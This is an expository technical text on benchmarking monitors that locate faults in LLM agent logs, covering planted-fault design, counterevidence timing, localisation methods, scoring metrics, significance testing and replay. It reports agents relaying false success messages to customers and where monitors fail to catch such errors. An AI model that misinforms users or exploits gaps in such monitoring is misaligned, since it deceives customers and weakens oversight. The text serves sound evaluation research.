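A monitor can find the wrong price only if something else in its input conflicts with that price. Natural failures often meet this condition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 of them, using AI-assisted annotation, and concluded that most of the runs already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. In about a third of the runs, an agent noticed a problem, but the response never removed the error from the task state.

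Planted faults do not always leave such evidence, and an ordinary score can fail to show when it is missing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a scripted program handles each request correctly and an injector changes one step, so all 400 runs have exact labels. He then showed a 14-billion-parameter language model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs.

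These look like weak but real detection rates. However, the model's input for each of these faulty runs was identical to its input for the clean twin, so it must have been flagging clean runs just as often. Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, makes this explicit:

D = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean twins flagged).

D was zero for the four kinds of fault. If a monitor flags 76% of both overpaid and correct refunds, its flags don't help distinguish between them.

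Comparing a faulty run with its clean twin helps show whether a low score comes from the monitor or from its input. If the two runs look the same in the monitor's input, no monitor can do better than D = 0, and the experimenter needs to supply more of the run. If they differ, a better monitor might find the fault. For faults that left the reply unchanged, D rose to 0.69 when Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, and to 1.00 with an instruction to check each step.

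A difference between the twins is still not quite enough, because a monitor in use has no twin for comparison. The run being monitored must itself contain the contradiction.

For one of the faults in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the experimenter overrides a guardrail so that it records an approval. Monitors did poorly on this fault, and the paper's explanation is that the guardrail also approves harmless requests in the clean run. The forged approval then looks the same as the real one, even when the two are compared. This is hard to reconcile with the audit, which requires the approved request to violate a policy. A working guardrail should have blocked that request in the clean run. If it approved the request in both runs, the override changed nothing, and adding evidence to the log could not fix the test case.

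### The fault contract and its four times

He and colleagues write a fault contract for each planted fault. It specifies the false statement, the record and moment it concerns, the source that can contradict it, why the contradiction is conclusive, and how an agent could get the contradicting information with its normal tools. They call this information counterevidence, and it has to meet five conditions. For example, the agent in the refund run might open the original card payment and see a charge of 40 euros.

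- **Authority.** The payment record must be at least as reliable about what the customer paid as the order database is.
- **Entity.** It must concern the same order, not another purchase by the same customer.
- **Scope.** It must describe the state that the false statement is about. A balance from before the purchase would be irrelevant.
- **Independence.** The experimenter must not have altered the payment record to agree with the false price.
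- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, the record must be enough to contradict the price.

Sufficiency is the hardest of these to judge. A card charge of 40 euros does not refute a price of 400 if the customer paid the rest with a voucher. Finding the item for 40 euros in today's catalogue does not refute it either. In nearly the same example, He and colleagues point out that shops change their prices, so nothing in the task requires an order from last month to match the current catalogue. An experimenter who knows the true price would easily mistake the catalogue for proof, but what only the experimenter knows does not count towards sufficiency.

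The protocol then records four times in each run.

| Time | What happens | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| T_F | The agent receives the false information | Step 3, when the database returns 400 |
| T_E | The last piece of counterevidence needed has appeared | Step 5, if the agent opens the card payment there |
| T_S | The agent first uses the affected fact, correctly or not | Step 7, when it enters the refund |
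| T_U | The agent first relies on the false value | Step 7, when it enters 400 |

An agent that relies on the false value at least once has adopted the fault. The agent can use the value before it first relies on it. If the agent searched at step 5 for a card payment of 400 euros to check the price, the search would depend on the false value without treating it as true. T_S would be 5 and T_U would still be 7. By definition, T_F < T_S ≤ T_U. T_E can fall anywhere, and it comes before T_F if the agent had already seen the card payment when the false price arrived. If the counterevidence never appears, T_E is infinite.

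He and colleagues sort runs by comparing when counterevidence arrives (T_E) with when first use occurs (T_S). Counterevidence is timely if it arrives before first use, late if it arrives afterwards, and absent if it never arrives. They use T_S because it exists whether or not the agent falls for the fault, so they can sort both kinds of run the same way.

Before a case enters the benchmark, they also require proof that timely counterevidence was possible. Starting from the false reply, there must be at least one permitted continuation in which

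T_E < T_S < ∞.

For the refund, someone would have to show that an agent at step 3, using only the identifiers and tools it has, can find and read the card payment before issuing any money. They would have to show this in the environment with the fault, because a clean run contains no false price to refute. If nobody finds a continuation that does this, He and colleagues leave the case out without claiming that none exists.

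They drew up a list of candidate cases for each of four kinds of fault, 602 in all, and checked each list in a fixed order until 30 cases had passed. Three of the five agents attempted each case up to three times, so the 120 cases produced 1,191 runs. The main results use one run for each agent and case.

### What the runs with adopted faults can support

The clearest results come from the blocked reservation change. The agent asks the airline's system to change a flight, and the system reports success but leaves the reservation as it was. An agent that reads the reservation again will see the old flight. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent adopted the fault, typically by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. These totals were calculated from the shares that He and colleagues report for each agent.

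| When the unchanged reservation appeared | Runs | Adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

The 101 runs support the claim that agents often pass a false success message on to customers. They do not show that agents ignore evidence, because in 84 of them the agent had no contrary evidence when it first relied on the message. A looser count includes all 44 runs in which the unchanged reservation appeared at some point, but the agent ignored evidence in only 17 of those. In the other 27, the reservation appeared after the agent had already spoken.

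Only the 17 runs show an agent relying on the false message when it had evidence contradicting that message. They make up 30% of the 57 runs with timely counterevidence, which is the right denominator. The overall adoption rate is 72% (101 of 141), so using it to measure how often agents ignored evidence would give more than twice the correct figure. The 30% also depends heavily on one agent, since the counts for individual agents imply that at least 13 of the 17 runs came from the smaller of the two DeepSeek models.

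The 57 runs in which the counterevidence never appeared support a different criticism, that the agents failed to check. He and colleagues had shown for every case that the agent could have read the reservation in time. It is unknown whether these agents would have believed the counterevidence if they had seen it.

In 26 of the 27 late runs, the agent no longer stood by the false claim at the end. Where the counterevidence had arrived before the first mistake, 14 of the 17 agents still stood by it. Neither number shows whether anyone repaired the booking, because an agent can withdraw its claim that the flight was changed and still leave the customer on the old flight.

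How often agents saw the evidence depended partly on the interface. He and colleagues compared 115 pairs of runs, with and without a cue that had led agents to read the reservation back. Without the cue, the number of runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18, and the number with a read-back before first use fell from 54 to zero. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115, although the fault was the same. In another check, they changed the reservation record to agree with the false message, and adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

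Comparisons between the groups in the table need more care, because the agents' own behavior determined which group they fell into. An agent that reads a reservation before speaking may be more careful in other ways too, and He and colleagues treat the differences as descriptive. Of the 89 combinations of agent and case with repeated runs, 11 changed groups between attempts.

A fault can be hard to notice even when the counterevidence is in view. Another fault moves a round trip's return date to before the outbound flight. Both dates arrive in the same reply, so the counterevidence is always timely, yet the agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. A third fault changes a booking's payment method but leaves a payment identifier that contradicts the change, and agents adopted it in 89 of 150 runs. The adoption rate for the fault in an item's option fell between these two, with 15 of 25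 runs adopting it when the counterevidence was timely and 32 of 33 when it came late.

*SSCBench* measures what agents do, but the timing of counterevidence also limits what a monitor can find. A monitor that reads only the finished log could catch the blocked reservation change from a contradiction in 44 of the 101 runs. It could catch the change from the log before the agent misinforms the customer only in the 17 runs where counterevidence appears in time. In the 57 runs with no contradiction in the log, the monitor would need to look up the reservation itself, or at least object that nobody had checked it.

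Keeping only the runs that adopted the fault would also change the mix of cases. All 40 runs that did not adopt the false message had timely counterevidence, so dropping them would lower the share with timely counterevidence from 40% to 17% and raise the share with none at all from 40% to 56%. Adopting a fault is not the same as failing the task, but keeping only failed runs would probably shift the mix in the same direction, leaving the monitor with a larger share of cases that cannot be solved from the log.

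All of this relies on locating the events correctly. He and colleagues had three people independently review 120 runs, with a fourth to settle disagreements. The three agreed closely on whether the agent had adopted the fault in each run (0.972 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic labels matched the reviewers' final labels in 111 of the 120 runs. General-purpose automated judges were much less reliable at finding where the agent first relied on the fault. The protocol also needs the fault to be a claim that some authoritative record can refute. There may be no such record for a badly written email or a poor choice of search terms.

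### CatchBench's admissibility bar

*SSCBench* checks whether a run contains legitimate evidence of the fault. *CatchBench* also checks for illegitimate evidence left behind by the planting process. It sets five tests, all of which a collection of planted faults must pass before its scores count as evidence about monitors. The researchers applied the tests to two collections of their own, together called CatchBench-Gold, and neither passed all five.

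| Test | File-level version | Named-value version |
|---|---|---|
| The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure | Pass | Undetermined |
| No rule based only on how the data was built finds the fault | Fail | Undetermined |
| Faulty and clean runs are otherwise comparable | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The label does not depend on any detector | Pass | Pass |
| People confirm that the fault is real, and the underlying data is sound | Not met | Not met |

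Both versions contain two kinds of fault. In a stale-state read, a step relies on information after another step has replaced it. In dropped grounding, a step lacks earlier information that it should use.

The file-level version starts from 188 successful runs in which agents fixed software. A program maps dependencies by linking each step that touches a file to the most recent earlier step that touched the same file. The researchers planted 82 stale-state reads by redirecting a link to an older step, and 106 cases of dropped grounding by deleting a link. The commands in the run stay the same, so a redirected link only simulates an agent using an old version of the file.

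With this construction, a monitor could get a perfect score without assessing whether a file is stale. In a clean run, every link goes to the most recent step on the same file, and both faults break that pattern. A rule that looks for the broken pattern picked out the altered step in all 188 faulty runs and flagged none of the 188 clean twins. The researchers repeated the planting with five random seeds and got the same result each time.

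For the named-value version, the researchers changed a value in the run itself and then drew the map from the altered record. They used 660 τ-bench runs. To plant dropped grounding in the refund run, they would replace the order number in the agent's request with a similar one from an unrelated run. For a stale-state read, they would insert a value from an earlier reply that a later reply had replaced. The collection offered 2,077 places in 614 runs to plant dropped grounding, but only 16 places in six runs to plant a stale-state read, which is too few for a benchmark.

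To test the dropped-grounding faults for giveaways, the researchers wrote six simple rules based on features such as the format of a value, its position in the run, the tool involved and the similarity of the spelling. The best rule beat random guessing by only 3.4 percentage points. A seventh program, which applies the definition of the fault, found the altered step every time, so the faults could be detected.

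*CatchBench* still records the result as undetermined. A rule that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found something in badly made data. The researchers tested this by planting giveaways, and three of the six rules responded to them. They have not shown this for the other three, including the spelling rule, which had come closest to the limit. They had also adjusted the planting method while watching these same checks, so a convincing pass would need new data and a fixed method.

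None of the six rules compares the altered request with the recorded reply that follows it, so they would miss the kind of mismatch that a frozen edit can leave.

An early version of the evaluation accidentally removed the true step from the list of candidates, so every method scored zero and the software declared the data inadmissible. The researchers found the error because the program that knows the definition of the fault also scored zero, when it should have scored 100%. Without that program, they might have blamed the planted faults.

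## Comparing localisation methods on the same saved runs

Suppose a shop wants to choose between two monitors for its refund agent. If each monitor read different runs, one might score higher only because its runs contained more obvious mistakes. Fixed-log replay removes that difference by giving every monitor the same saved runs, without executing anything again.

1. The experimenter saves each run with its original step numbers and keeps the answer key in a separate file.
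2. The experimenter removes anything that would give the answer away. For AgentChaosBench, the collection of runs behind *When Agentic Executions Fail*, this meant deleting the injection markers and hiding the folder names, because the folders sorted the runs by type of fault.
3. Every method receives the same log and the same background material, such as the shop's refund policy.
4. The experimenter stores each method's answer for each run, including refusals and unreadable output.
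5. A program converts the answers to the benchmark's own step numbers, as *DeFA* (2026) does for every method it compares, and checks them against the key.

The conversion can determine whether an answer is counted as right. *CoLFA* (2026) treats a tool's reply as part of the step that called the tool. Under that convention, the wrong price in the refund run belongs to step 2, where the agent queried the database, so a monitor that answered "step 3" would be off by one step.

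Because the runs are fixed, differences in score cannot come from the agent, its tools or a lucky attempt at the task, but they can still come from chance in the monitors. AgentChaosBench ran the language model DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time on the same logs, and 48% of its first-choice answers were different, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a point.

Replaying a fixed log cannot show what would have happened after an alarm. The refund log continues to step 9 whatever a monitor reports at step 3. The agent might have checked the price again if someone had warned it, or it might have ignored the warning. Finding out requires running the agent again from step 3.

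### Reading the whole log, one step at a time, or by halves

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the decisive step in Who&When. In all-at-once reading, the model receives the complete log and names an agent and a step. In step-by-step reading, it receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to contain a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half and repeats the choice until one step remains.

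These procedures can fail in different ways on the refund run. A step-by-step reader reaches the price of 400 euros at step 3, before anything in the log contradicts it. If it accepts that step and then sees a card payment of 40 euros at step 5, it can flag a later step but cannot return to step 3. Binary search can go wrong at its first choice, because the overpayment at step 7 may lead it to choose the second half of the log. The all-at-once reader has both amounts available, but finding them among everything else becomes harder as the run gets longer.

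The first results, from 2025, used GPT-4o. Who&When has two parts: 126 runs of automatically assembled agent teams, with at most ten steps each, and 58 runs of Magentic-One, a hand-built agent team, with up to 130 steps each. The accuracies below are for the setting where GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
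|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods found the step less often than random choice. On the Magentic-One runs, step-by-step reading did best, but 8.8% and 3.5% are only five and two runs out of 57. It also used more tokens, about 88,000 per run compared with 17,000 for all-at-once reading. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods, using all-at-once reading to pick the agent and step-by-step reading to search only that agent's steps. The combination found 12.3% of the steps and used about 149,000 tokens.

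Newer models do much better with an equally simple request. *TRAJDEBUG* gave seven of them the complete logs and asked for the critical step. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 27.6% of the Magentic-One runs and 46.8% of the short runs.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) keeps GPT-4o but changes the procedure. Its method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to the steps that supplied the information used there. It separately looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and GPT-4o judges for each one whether correcting it would have saved the run. The method identified the correct step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the short ones, the highest step accuracies in the paper's comparison. Three newer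 models were less accurate than GPT-4o with the same procedure, so a pipeline developed with one model may not suit another.

Their comparison mixes scores from other papers with scores from their own reruns, using the published score when it was higher. This favours the competing methods, but the scores come from different set-ups. CHIEF, a method that builds a causal graph of the run, scores 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs in Liao and colleagues' comparison and 19.0% in *TRAJDEBUG*'s. Even the scores for plain step-by-step reading vary a lot. With three newer models, *ReCast* measured 17% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs, about twice the 2025 figure.

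*TRAJDEBUG* provides a better comparison because it tested ten existing approaches and its own on the same 869 failed runs from seven sources. Its method collects local mistakes, each supported by quotations from the log. It then discards those that the agent repaired or that had no lasting effect, and chooses the critical step from the rest. The method averaged 34.1% correct across the seven sources, compared with 31.3% for asking Gemini 3.1 Pro directly. That average gives a set of 49 runs the same weight as one of 400. If every run is weighted equally, the reported percentages come to 364 correct answers for the method and 346 for Gemini. On the largest set, 400 customer-service runs, the two differed by one run.

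### Checking rules and training a tracer

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit checks before a language model gives its verdict. It first converts logs from different systems into one format. A language model then writes rules that the run should obey. Some rules come from the tools' schemas and the shop's policy, and apply to the whole run. Others come from what the agent has already read. Each rule has a guard, a condition that determines when to apply it.

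In the refund run, a policy might limit refunds to the amount paid. The guard would activate this rule only when the agent calls the refund tool. If the agent had seen a card payment of 40 euros at step 5, the request for 400 at step 7 would break the rule, and AgentRx would record the violation with both amounts as evidence. A program can check this kind of rule, while a second language model checks rules that need interpretation, such as one requiring the agent to summarise a reply correctly.

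A final model, the judge, reads the run and the list of violations and names the critical step. It may overrule a violation or answer that the evidence is inconclusive. In this example, the list would point to step 7, and the judge would have to trace the amount back to step 3 itself, unless another rule had compared the two prices at step 5.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step localisation by an average of 75% in relative terms over earlier work, on a benchmark of 170 failed runs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which describes an earlier version with 115 runs, reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points over prompting a model directly. In *TRAJDEBUG*'s comparison, AgentRx averaged 23.1%, lower than prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro directly. It beat *TRAJDEBUG*'s method on the Magentic-One runs, by 25.9% to 22.4%, but found only 5.8% of the critical steps in long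 programming runs.

Part of the difference may come from the labels. AgentRx looks for the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover. In one Who&When run, Barke and colleagues found that the agents recovered from the labelled mistake by switching from a web browser to a file reader, and that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. If AgentRx picked that later step, its answer would not match the Who&When label and would be scored as wrong.

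Another approach is to train a model, called a tracer, on labelled runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that the 8-billion-parameter tracer from *AgenTracer* located mistakes in Who&When better than larger models. In Liao and colleagues' table, it found 20.7% of the mistaken steps in the Magentic-One runs and 37.3% in the short ones, against 5.2% and 15.9% for GPT-4o reading each run all at once. Claude Opus 4.6 has since exceeded both tracer figures without special training, though in a different set-up.

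Tracers need different amounts of labelled data. *StepFinder*'s classifier needs a label for each faulty step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares that classifier with a method called OAT, which learns only what successful runs look like, so it needs no such labels.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* assigns whole runs to either the training set or the test set, so steps from one run never appear in both. But if an experimenter made five versions of one refund run, each with its own planted fault, this rule could still put four in the training set and the fifth in the test set. A tracer could then recognise the order and notice which value had changed. Keeping all versions of a run in the same set prevents this.

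### Returning a range of steps

A developer may prefer a range of steps that probably contains the fault to a single step that is probably wrong. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) produces such ranges with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set the size of each range.

In the simplest version for faults that tend to come early, a language model gives every step a suspicion score. For a run with a known label, the experimenter adds the scores from step 1 up to the labelled step and divides by the length of the run. The experimenter does this for n labelled runs, called the calibration set, and sorts the results. If α is the share of misses the developer will accept, the threshold is the result in position

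⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new run, the range starts at step 1 and extends as far as it can before its total exceeds the threshold.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest result. If the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its own result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the range contains the labelled step. More generally, and ignoring ties,

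1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the labelled step) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This holds even if the suspicion scores are poor, because poor scores lead to longer ranges. Feng and colleagues measure this drawback by the removal rate, the share of the run that the developer no longer has to read. If the range for the refund run covers steps 1 to 6, it contains the wrong price and removes three of nine steps, or 33%. Their best result for contiguous ranges on Who&When was similar, removing an average of 31% of the run at 80% coverage.

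The removal rate can also look good when the monitor has found very little. Feng and colleagues planted faults in teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, and built one set in which most faults came early. In DyLAN's runs, an untrained model that scored hardly better than chance removed 64% of the steps, and a trained model that scored much better removed 65%. Nearly all of the reduction seems to have come from the faults' tendency to come early, which a rule that looks only at position could also exploit. When most of the faults came late, the same filter removed about 20% with either model, and filtering from the other end worked better.

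The guarantee requires that the new run be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A threshold set on planted faults therefore carries no guarantee for natural ones unless runs with the two kinds of fault are exchangeable. Even two collections of natural failures can differ too much. The decisive steps in Who&When tend to come early, while those in the customer-service and programming runs that *TRAJDEBUG* added often come in the middle or later. A threshold calibrated on Who&When could exclude many of the decisive steps in the added runs.

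The 80% is also an average over runs. A method could cover 95% of wrong prices and 50% of misread deadlines and still meet the target, if two-thirds of the runs had wrong prices.

### Scoring an answer of step 7

Suppose the shop uses one agent to look up orders and another to issue refunds, so that the agent-level score is meaningful. The answer key for the refund run lists step 3 and the lookup agent, but a monitor picks step 7.

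| Metric | Rule | Score for an answer of step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | The answer equals the labelled step | 0 |
| Within k steps | The answer is at most k steps away | 0 for k = 1 or 3, 1 for k = 5 |
| Agent-level accuracy | The answer names the labelled agent | 0, because the refund agent acts at step 7 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the labelled step's place in a ranked list | 1/2 if the monitor ranked step 7 first and step 3 second |
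| Coverage | The returned range contains the labelled step | 1 for steps 3 to 7, 0 for steps 5 to 7 |

If one agent had handled the whole refund, the answer would have received full marks for naming the agent and none for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the agent score is therefore coarser than the step score and doesn't necessarily rise or fall with it. In the 2025 results, all-at-once reading was the best of the three methods at finding the agent and the worst at finding the step.

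Some benchmarks accept several answers. *RecordRoute* (2026) scores a prediction against a set of acceptable agents and a set of acceptable steps. If the answer key accepted both the step where the wrong price entered and the step where the agent first relied on it, step 7 would count as fully correct.

Allowing a margin of k steps suits a developer who will read the nearby steps anyway, but it makes the fault very easy to locate in short runs. In the nine-step refund run, a margin of three around step 3 accepts steps 1 to 6, so a random guess succeeds two times in three. Zhang and colleagues left out the short runs when they measured accuracy with a margin. *DeFA* includes them, and for step-by-step reading with one model it reports 27.2% exact accuracy and 60.9% accuracy within three steps. The second figure is hard to interpret because about two-thirds of those runs have ten steps or fewer.

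The best method can also depend on the size of the margin. On the Magentic-One runs, step-by-step reading was the best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods at a margin of one, with 14.7% against 12.1% for all-at-once reading. At a margin of five, all-at-once reading led with 43.1%, against 33.6% for step-by-step reading.

*ReCast* scores ranked lists with Hit@k, the share of runs in which the labelled step is among the first k answers, and with mean reciprocal rank, the average over all runs of 1 divided by the labelled step's rank, or 0 if the step is missing. A monitor that always ranks the labelled step second has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, as does one that ranks it first in half of the runs and leaves it out in the other half. With the first monitor, a developer would always find the fault by checking the top two steps of each run, but never by checking only the top one.

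A monitor may also abstain. Counting abstentions as errors measures how many faults the monitor finds overall, while excluding them measures how far a developer can trust the answers it gives. A benchmark that reports just the second number rewards monitors for answering only the easy cases, so it also needs to report the share of runs the monitor answered.

### Giving the monitor more, less or better input

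Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods with the correct answer to the agents' task supplied. This raised the accuracy of step-by-step reading on the short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. A developer debugging an agent on test questions has those answers, but a monitor watching customers' refunds usually doesn't, so the results without answers are more relevant to monitoring.

AgentChaosBench compares raw logs with a structured version. Each run is made up of spans. A span records one operation, such as a tool call or a model request, with its duration and status. The median raw log contains about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000. The structured version gives each span one line with its name, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. This shortened one span from 13,802 characters to 245.

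The main task was to name the type of fault from one log, choosing among ten types and "no fault". DeepSeek-v4-pro was right on 24.8% of the faulty runs with the structured logs and 21.6% with the raw ones, compared with about 9% for random guessing. With three guesses, it was right on 34.0% with the structured logs and 36.0% with the raw ones. The raw logs cost $16.45 to process and the structured ones $1.91, so the shorter format saved most of the money with little or no loss of accuracy. It could still hide some faults, because the preview would leave out a wrong price that appeared late in a long reply.

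A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was 19.2% accurate with the structured logs and 15.2% accurate with the raw ones. But only 225 of the 275 raw logs fitted into its input, and 40% of its answers for those contained no readable ranking. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the diagnosis and the model's ability to finish an answer.

The models were also poor at finding the component where the fault occurred. Their first choice was right in 20% to 31% of the 225 runs with a labelled location. The best model named both the type and the location correctly in 22%. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the planted loop among its first three guesses in only 2 of 25 runs, even though the structured logs clearly show how often each call repeats.

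In a second experiment, the researchers also gave the models the clean twin of each run. The share of runs where the right fault type was among a model's first three guesses rose by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points, with the biggest gain for the largest of the three models. That model's recall rose by 55 points on oversized outputs and by 35 points on slow tools, where the clean twin shows the expected size or duration.

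Recall fell by 5 to 15 points for corrupted tool replies, the kind of fault in the refund run. This is surprising, because placing 40 beside 400 should make the change easier to see. The researchers suggest that a plausible but wrong reply has no consistent textual difference that the models recognise as corruption. The second log also doubled the amount to read. The researchers left out Qwen3.5-9B because it failed to give a valid answer in more than half of these cases. A monitor in use has no twin run, so the gains mainly show which faults need a reference for comparison.

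### Detecting reliance and locating it

He and colleagues tested whether automated judges could replace the human reviewers of *SSCBench*. Each judge had to decide whether an agent had adopted the planted fault and find the step where it first relied on the false value. In the refund run, the correct answers are "yes" and step 7. Step 3 would be wrong here, although most localisation benchmarks would accept it.

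The test used 40 clean runs and the 120 faulty runs that people had reviewed. Of the faulty runs, 88 contained an adopted fault. The table gives the F1 score for adoption, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of "yes" answers that were right and recall (R) is the share of adopted faults that the judge found. The last column counts a missing answer as wrong.

| Judge | Adoption F1 | Gave a step | Exact step |
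|---|---|---|---|
| Check of replies against their schema | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Language model with run, tools and policy | 0.64 | 52% | 34% |
| The same with the fault contract | 0.82 | 80% | 49% |
| AgentRx as published, on one kind of fault | 0.87 | 97% | 43% |
| AgentRx adapted to the fault contract | 0.82 | 81% | 51% |
| Step attribution from Who&When | none | 100% | 47% |
| Rules mined from clean database states | 0.77 | 84% | 0% |

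He and colleagues conclude that the judges are better at detecting whether an agent adopted a fault than at locating the step where it first relied on that fault. The mined rules show this most clearly. They reacted to most of the adopted faults but never at the exact step, although they came within one step for 51% of all adopted faults. For the fault that moves a return date, they had a perfect F1 score but found none of the exact steps.

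However, a judge that answered "yes" for all 120 faulty runs would get a higher F1 score for adoption than any judge tested on the full set. Its precision would be 88/120 and its recall 1, giving an F1 score of 0.85. Most of the judges said "yes" too often. The adapted AgentRx reported adoption in 16 of 30 faulty runs where the agent had avoided the fault, compared with 8 of 39 clean runs. In many of those 16 runs, it was probably detecting the planted fault rather than the agent's reliance on it.

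Missing answers also affect the ranking. The adapted AgentRx found the exact step most often, 45 times out of 88. But when the language model without the fault contract gave a step, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 63% for AgentRx and 47% for the Who&When method, which always answered. A developer who wants few false leads might prefer the language model without the contract, even though it found only about a third of the steps.

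The adapted AgentRx recognised 93% of adopted faults when evidence contradicting the false value appeared in the log before the agent used that value, 90% when the evidence appeared afterwards, and 9% when the log contained no such evidence. A judge's overall score therefore depends on how many runs of each kind the benchmark contains.

### Deciding whether one method is better

Suppose two methods read the same 100 runs. Both are right on 22 and both are wrong on 50. Method A alone is right on 18, and method B alone on 10. A's accuracy is 40% and B's is 32%. The 72 runs where both are right or both are wrong do not favour either method, so the comparison depends on the other 28.

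If the methods were equally good, each of these 28 runs would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 28 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(28,18) + C(28,19) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.18,

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 28 runs. An advantage of eight points would thus arise by chance almost one time in five. If the methods kept disagreeing at the same rates, it would take about 340 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

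The test needs the answers to individual runs, so the experimenter stores them, but the totals alone can sometimes rule out a clear result. Liao and colleagues' lead of 3.45 points over CHIEF on the 58 Magentic-One runs is a difference of two runs. Even if the methods differed only on those two runs, p would be 0.5. In *SSCBench*, the adapted AgentRx's lead of four runs over the Who&When method could not give a p below 0.125.

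All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which planted faults often are not. Suppose the 100 runs come from 20 original refunds with five faults in each. If one original has a confusing policy document that only method A handles well, A may win on all five versions. Let ρ be the correlation between the methods' differences in score on two faults from the same original, and m the number of faults per original. The 100 runs then carry the information of

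100 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, this is 100/2.2, or about 45. The 95% interval for A's advantage, roughly −2 to 18 points if the runs were independent, widens to about −7 to 23.

AgentChaosBench has 250 faulty runs but only 25 inputs, each used with ten faults. At the same correlation, those runs would provide about as much information as 68 independent runs. The actual correlation may be lower, since faults such as a timeout and a forged approval have little in common, but estimating it requires the benchmark to record which runs share an input.

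He and colleagues allow for this grouping with a cluster bootstrap. In the refund example, a program would draw 20 originals at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, take all five faults from each, and recalculate A's advantage. Repeating this many times (He and colleagues use 2,000 draws) shows how much the advantage depends on the particular originals. Allowing for the grouping also helps in planning a benchmark. With a correlation of 0.3, planting one more fault in each of the 20 refunds would raise the effective number of runs from 45 to 48, while planting the same 20 faults in four new refunds would raise it to about 55.

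## Re-running a saved run to test a diagnosis

If a monitor flags step 7 in the refund run and the answer key lists step 3, a developer can still test the monitor's answer with re-execution replay, which shows what a correction would have changed. She restores the shop's systems and the agent's conversation to just before step 7, replaces the request for 400 euros with one for 40, and lets the same agent finish the job. If the refund now comes out right, the correction works.

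One repetition proves little, because the agent may act differently each time. The developer lets it continue several times from the same point and records the share of attempts that succeed. She also needs to know how often it succeeds without the correction. If the agent notices the overpayment and cancels it in two out of five attempts without the correction, and succeeds equally often with it, the runs give no evidence that the correction helped.

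### Restoring the moment before a step

To continue from step 7, the developer has to restore the order database, the payment records and the exact messages the agent had read and written by then. If the shop's software makes random choices, such as which requests time out, the restored copy should continue the same sequence of random numbers. The developer also has to restore running processes, such as a browser logged in to the payment system.

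In a benchmark with planted faults, the developer also has to restore the software that plants them. Suppose this software changes the price in every reply about this order. If she restores only the database, an agent that looks up the order again will see the unaltered price of 40 euros. The agent may then recover from the fault regardless of what correction the monitor proposed.

An investigator can return to a chosen step in a saved run by loading a snapshot saved at that step, or by executing the recorded actions again from the beginning. A third option is to restart only the agent's software and feed it the replies from the log. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, which does this for teams of agents. It intercepts every model or tool call made before the chosen step and returns the logged result. If a call differs from the log in position or content,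 the replay stops.

Feeding the agent logged replies restores what it saw but not the changes it made to outside systems. If the developer resumes the refund run at step 9, the agent has read a confirmation that 400 euros went out, but no payment took place in the restored shop. If the agent then tries to cancel the payment, it will find nothing to cancel. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside systems.

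Two states can also look the same but behave differently. *Lost in Recovery* gives the example of a configuration file that changes without affecting what is on the screen. In their experiments, the researchers replayed the actions of each successful run several times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time.

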